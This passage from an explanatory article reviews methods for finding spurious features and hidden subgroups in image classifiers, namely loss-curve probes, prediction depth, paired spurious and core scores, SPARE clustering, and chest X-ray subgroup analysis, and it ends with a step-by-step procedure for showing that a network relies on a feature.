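where $s_i$ is the example's list of losses after each epoch and $N_k(s_i)$ is the set of its nearest probes. If 14 of the 20 are mislabelled, the probability of a wrong label is 70%.

Suppose an image has losses of 2.8, 2.6, 1.5 and 0.4 over four epochs. The table compares it with three invented probes.

| Probe | Losses over four epochs | Distance after two epochs | Distance after four epochs |
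|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Minority | 3.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Wrong label | 3.0, 3.2, 3.0, 2.4 | 0.63 | 2.58 |

After two epochs, the image's losses are fairly close to those of both the minority probe and the mislabelled probe. Only the later losses clearly separate the two probes, because the network learns the minority example sooner than the mislabelled one.

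On ImageNet, the method identified the type of about 82% of test probes from the four most distinct categories, and about 78% when two categories with overlapping curves were added. Siddiqui and colleagues also used the whole annotated validation set as probes to find minority examples in Waterbirds and CelebA, and matched or outperformed Just Train Twice. Using the validation set this way avoids the search for a stopping point but requires group annotations. Without minority probes, the method would have to assign a waterbird on land to another type, such as atypical or mislabelled. It also can't separate types with similar loss curves, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge.

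### How early in the network an example is decided

Loss curves follow an example through training. *Prediction depth* follows it through the layers of the network. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the label from the training examples with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this prediction no longer changes:

$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f^{k}_{\text{knn}}(x) = f^{i}_{\text{knn}}(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}.$$

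If the predictions at six layers are land, water, land, water, water and water, the depth is 4. Easy examples tend to have a low depth.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) use this measure to look for spurious features that are easier for a network than the core feature. They call a spurious feature harmful to a model if breaking its correlation with the label would make the task harder for that model. To test this, they used Domino images with the core picture at the bottom and the spurious one at the top, both of which always matched the label in training. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked the top half of the images and measured accuracy again. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

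| Core picture | Accuracy after blanking a harder spurious picture | Accuracy after blanking an easier spurious picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% (photographs, 6.8) | 50.8% (digits, 2.2) |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% (photographs, 6.8) | 50.5% (digits, 2.2) |
| Digits (2.2) | 99.5% (photographs, 6.8) | 68.8% (characters with a white patch, 1.1) |

Before blanking, accuracy on held-out images was at least 98.9% in all six cases. There was no performance gap to detect, because the data contained no minority examples, yet three of the networks relied on the spurious half. The middle column also serves as a control. Blanking half of the picture does not in itself confuse a network, so the large drops in the last column come from losing the feature. (The result for the white patch varied by 20 points between runs.)

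Murali and colleagues recommend looking at the distribution of depths from the first epochs. In their experiments, a cluster of examples with a low depth revealed the spurious feature within two epochs. But such a cluster shows only that the network has found an easy feature. The digits have a depth of 2.2 whether they are the spurious or the core feature, so a low depth is a reason to investigate but isn't evidence that the feature is spurious.

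Whether a feature is harmful also depends on the network. In one of their examples, the position of a white patch indicates whether a digit is odd or even. An ordinary fully connected network can use the patch, but a network that ignores the position of each part of the image cannot.

### Scoring the two features separately

Most difficulty scores give each example one number, which mixes the difficulty of the bird with that of the background. Fazla and Hashemi demonstrate this with EL2N, a common score that measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The scores of two Waterbirds images changed considerably when they removed the backgrounds from the dataset and retrained the model. A common bird can therefore appear harder than an unusual one just because of its background.

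Their June 2026 method trains two models and gives each example two scores:

1. Train a spurious model $f_s$. After each epoch, set the weight of every example to $\exp(-\ell_i/\text{median}(\ell))$, where $\ell_i$ is its current loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times that loss gets 0.00005. The model therefore learns mostly from the examples it already finds easy.
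2. Freeze $f_s$ and train a core model $f_c$ with the loss $\ell(y_i,\, f_c(x_i) + \log f_s(x_i))$, weighting the classes equally.
3. Average each model's loss on each example over that model's training epochs. This gives a spurious score and a core score.

In the second step, the core model has to learn what the spurious model doesn't explain. Suppose the spurious model is 95% confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird. The added terms are $\log 0.05 = -3.00$ for "waterbird" and $\log 0.95 = -0.05$ for "landbird", so the core model has to score "waterbird" 2.94 higher than "landbird" just to reach a probability of 50%. Learning the background again therefore helps the core model little, as with uLA, which corrects its outputs in much the same way. Fazla and Hashemi use the correction to score examples.

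If the spurious model learns the background and the core model learns the bird, the two scores would distinguish cases that a single score mixes together:

| Spurious score | Core score | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clearly visible waterbird on water |
| Low | High | Half-hidden waterbird on water |
| High | Low | Clearly visible waterbird on land |
| High | High | Half-hidden waterbird on land, or a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" |

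A wrong label can still look like a hard minority example. To check the scores, Fazla and Hashemi also trained a model on the birds alone. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the scores agreed closely with that model's losses (cosine similarity 0.918).

They use the scores to select a small training set. They cluster the examples by their loss curves under the spurious model and draw at random from the cluster with high losses. If that doesn't fill the set, they add examples from the other cluster. For larger sets they add the examples with the lowest core scores, and for small sets they add examples spread evenly over the range of core scores. The table gives worst-group test accuracy from their runs, with equal weight for each class.

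| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | UrbanCars variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| 10% balanced by true groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |

Training on a tenth of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 10.8 points compared with training on the full dataset, but lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. This subset size suits Waterbirds because a tenth is about 480 images, enough for all 240 minority images and an equal number from the majority. Selecting the images with the highest EL2N did almost as well, so Waterbirds provides little evidence that separate scores are needed. The UrbanCars variant provides much more evidence, because selecting by EL2N did far worse than random selection there.

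Like EIIL and XRM, the method assumes that the spurious feature is the easiest to learn. If the first model learns the bird instead, the "spurious score" measures how hard the bird is to recognise. Neither score by itself can show whether this has happened, so checking requires changing the image.

### From clusters to green leaves

Yang and colleagues examined Restricted ImageNet without knowing which spurious features it contained. They clustered each class with SPARE, then looked for clusters whose images their ResNet-50 often misclassified. They found that the model classified many frogs as insects.

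The insect class had split into a cluster of 18,974 images with an accuracy of about 100% and a cluster of 7,026 with an accuracy of 36%. Green leaves were visible in the images of one cluster. GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, also highlighted the leaves, and still did so at the end of training. A network that treats green leaves as a sign of insects would also mistake frogs on leaves for insects, so this explanation accounts for both observations.

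The clusters alone would not have been enough to show reliance on a spurious feature for insects. Cats split into a cluster of 3,236 images with 100% accuracy and one of 3,264 with 9%, a wider gap than for insects, but Yang and colleagues identify no spurious feature for cats. The direction of the errors on frogs and the leaves visible in the images strengthened the case for insects.

Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand. With these labels, they could measure how much of the minority group each method found and how accurate the final model was on that group.

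| Method | Minority recall | Average accuracy | Minority insects | Minority frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 96.0% | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| Class balancing | – | 95.9% | 93.7% | 80.8% |
| EIIL | 78.8% | 93.1% | 88.3% | 69.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 82.6% | 92.8% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 94.8% | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 92.3% |

SPARE found the largest share of the minority and improved both groups, by 1.2 points for insects and 11.5 for frogs. The comparison of recall somewhat favours SPARE, because its own clusters suggested the feature that Yang and colleagues labelled. A method that had found a different spurious feature would score badly. But the rival methods could use the hand-made labels for tuning.

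The improvements in accuracy are weak evidence that the network relied on leaves. Class balancing helped the minority insects slightly more than SPARE did, without using information about leaves. All the frog accuracies are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test group had only 26 frogs. SPARE's improvement would then be three more correct answers. GradCAM highlighted leaves, which supports the explanation, but this doesn't show how the predictions would change without them. A direct test would be to replace the leaves behind insects with another background and put leaves behind frogs.

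### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

In medicine, knowing why a model fails on a group is especially important, because the cause determines the remedy. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues looked for such groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, then clustered the images using both the network's predictions and features from CLIP, a general model of images and text. They fitted 15 clusters on the validation set and applied them to 22,281 test images.

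Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and camera position. Since the true hidden groups are unknown, Bissoto and colleagues tested the clusters in four ways:

- They compared each group with all the other images and corrected for the number of comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly for 11 of the 15 groups, sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the model detects) for 7 and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it classifies correctly) for 10.
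- They looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common or rare in each group. Camera position and medical devices often were, but some groups had no clear explanation.
- They added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each correlated with the disease. The clusters separated all four combinations of marks and recovered the differences in accuracy between them.
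- They used membership of one poorly performing group, in which many patients had pacemakers, to retrain the network with group DRO. Balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

The artificial marks are the strongest evidence that the method can find spurious features, because Bissoto and colleagues knew where they had put them. The pacemaker result is much less certain, because the annotations covered only 200 test images, and a balanced accuracy of around 70% on so few images has a standard error of about 3 points. Bissoto and colleagues also didn't remove pacemakers from images to see whether the predictions changed.

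In the worst group, the network predicted cardiomegaly for nearly everyone, so sensitivity was 98%, specificity was 2%, and the 61% accuracy was almost the same as the share of patients who had the disease. Because the clustering uses the network's predictions, it can collect images with high predicted scores into one group, which will have high sensitivity and low specificity whatever caused the high scores. The network was also unusually poor at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in this group (an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance), but comparing only patients with similar scores tends to lower AUROC too.

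Bissoto and colleagues state that their analysis establishes associations, not causes, and they recommend different responses depending on what explains the gap. If a group differs in a medically relevant way, such as age or body mass, the model may need recalibrating for that group. If the image is harder to interpret, the patient may need another image. For example, an X-ray taken from front to back magnifies the heart, which makes cardiomegaly harder to judge even when no spurious feature is involved. If the network is relying on a spurious feature such as a pacemaker, debiasing is appropriate. If a group's high error rate has no known explanation, its cases can still be sent to a specialist for review.

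### Steps that justify the claim

Changing a feature and observing a change in the predictions is enough to show that a network relies on it, provided the edit changes nothing else that matters. To show that this reliance causes a particular gap, a developer also has to connect the feature to the errors. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Measure the gap within one class, on images that the network did not train on. This removes most of the effect of class size and prevents memorisation from hiding the gap.
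2. Check the labels of the flagged images and set the wrong ones aside.
3. Name the suspected feature and annotate it by hand in a random sample of the class, without looking at the network's predictions. Annotating only the flagged images would not reveal how common the feature is elsewhere.
4. Compare images with and without the feature in which the core feature is equally clear. With more than two classes, check that the errors go to the class that the feature usually accompanies, as they did for frogs and insects.
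5. Edit the feature while leaving the core feature intact, both removing it where it helps and adding it where it misleads. Make a similar edit to an irrelevant part of the image as a control, like the harder spurious pictures in the experiment by Murali and colleagues. Record the change in the outputs as well as the predicted class, since other spurious features can keep the class the same.
6. Measure how much of the gap disappears, and repeat the test on other training runs before making a claim about more than one network.

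In Kumar's run on Waterbirds, for instance, accuracy was 93.6% for waterbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land. Suppose that pasting the birds from the land images onto water raised their accuracy to 85%. The background would then account for 27.7 of the 36.3 points, and the other 8.6 would need another explanation, such as birds that are harder to recognise. If accuracy stayed at 57.3%, the gap would not show reliance on the background, even if the flagged images closely matched the minority group.
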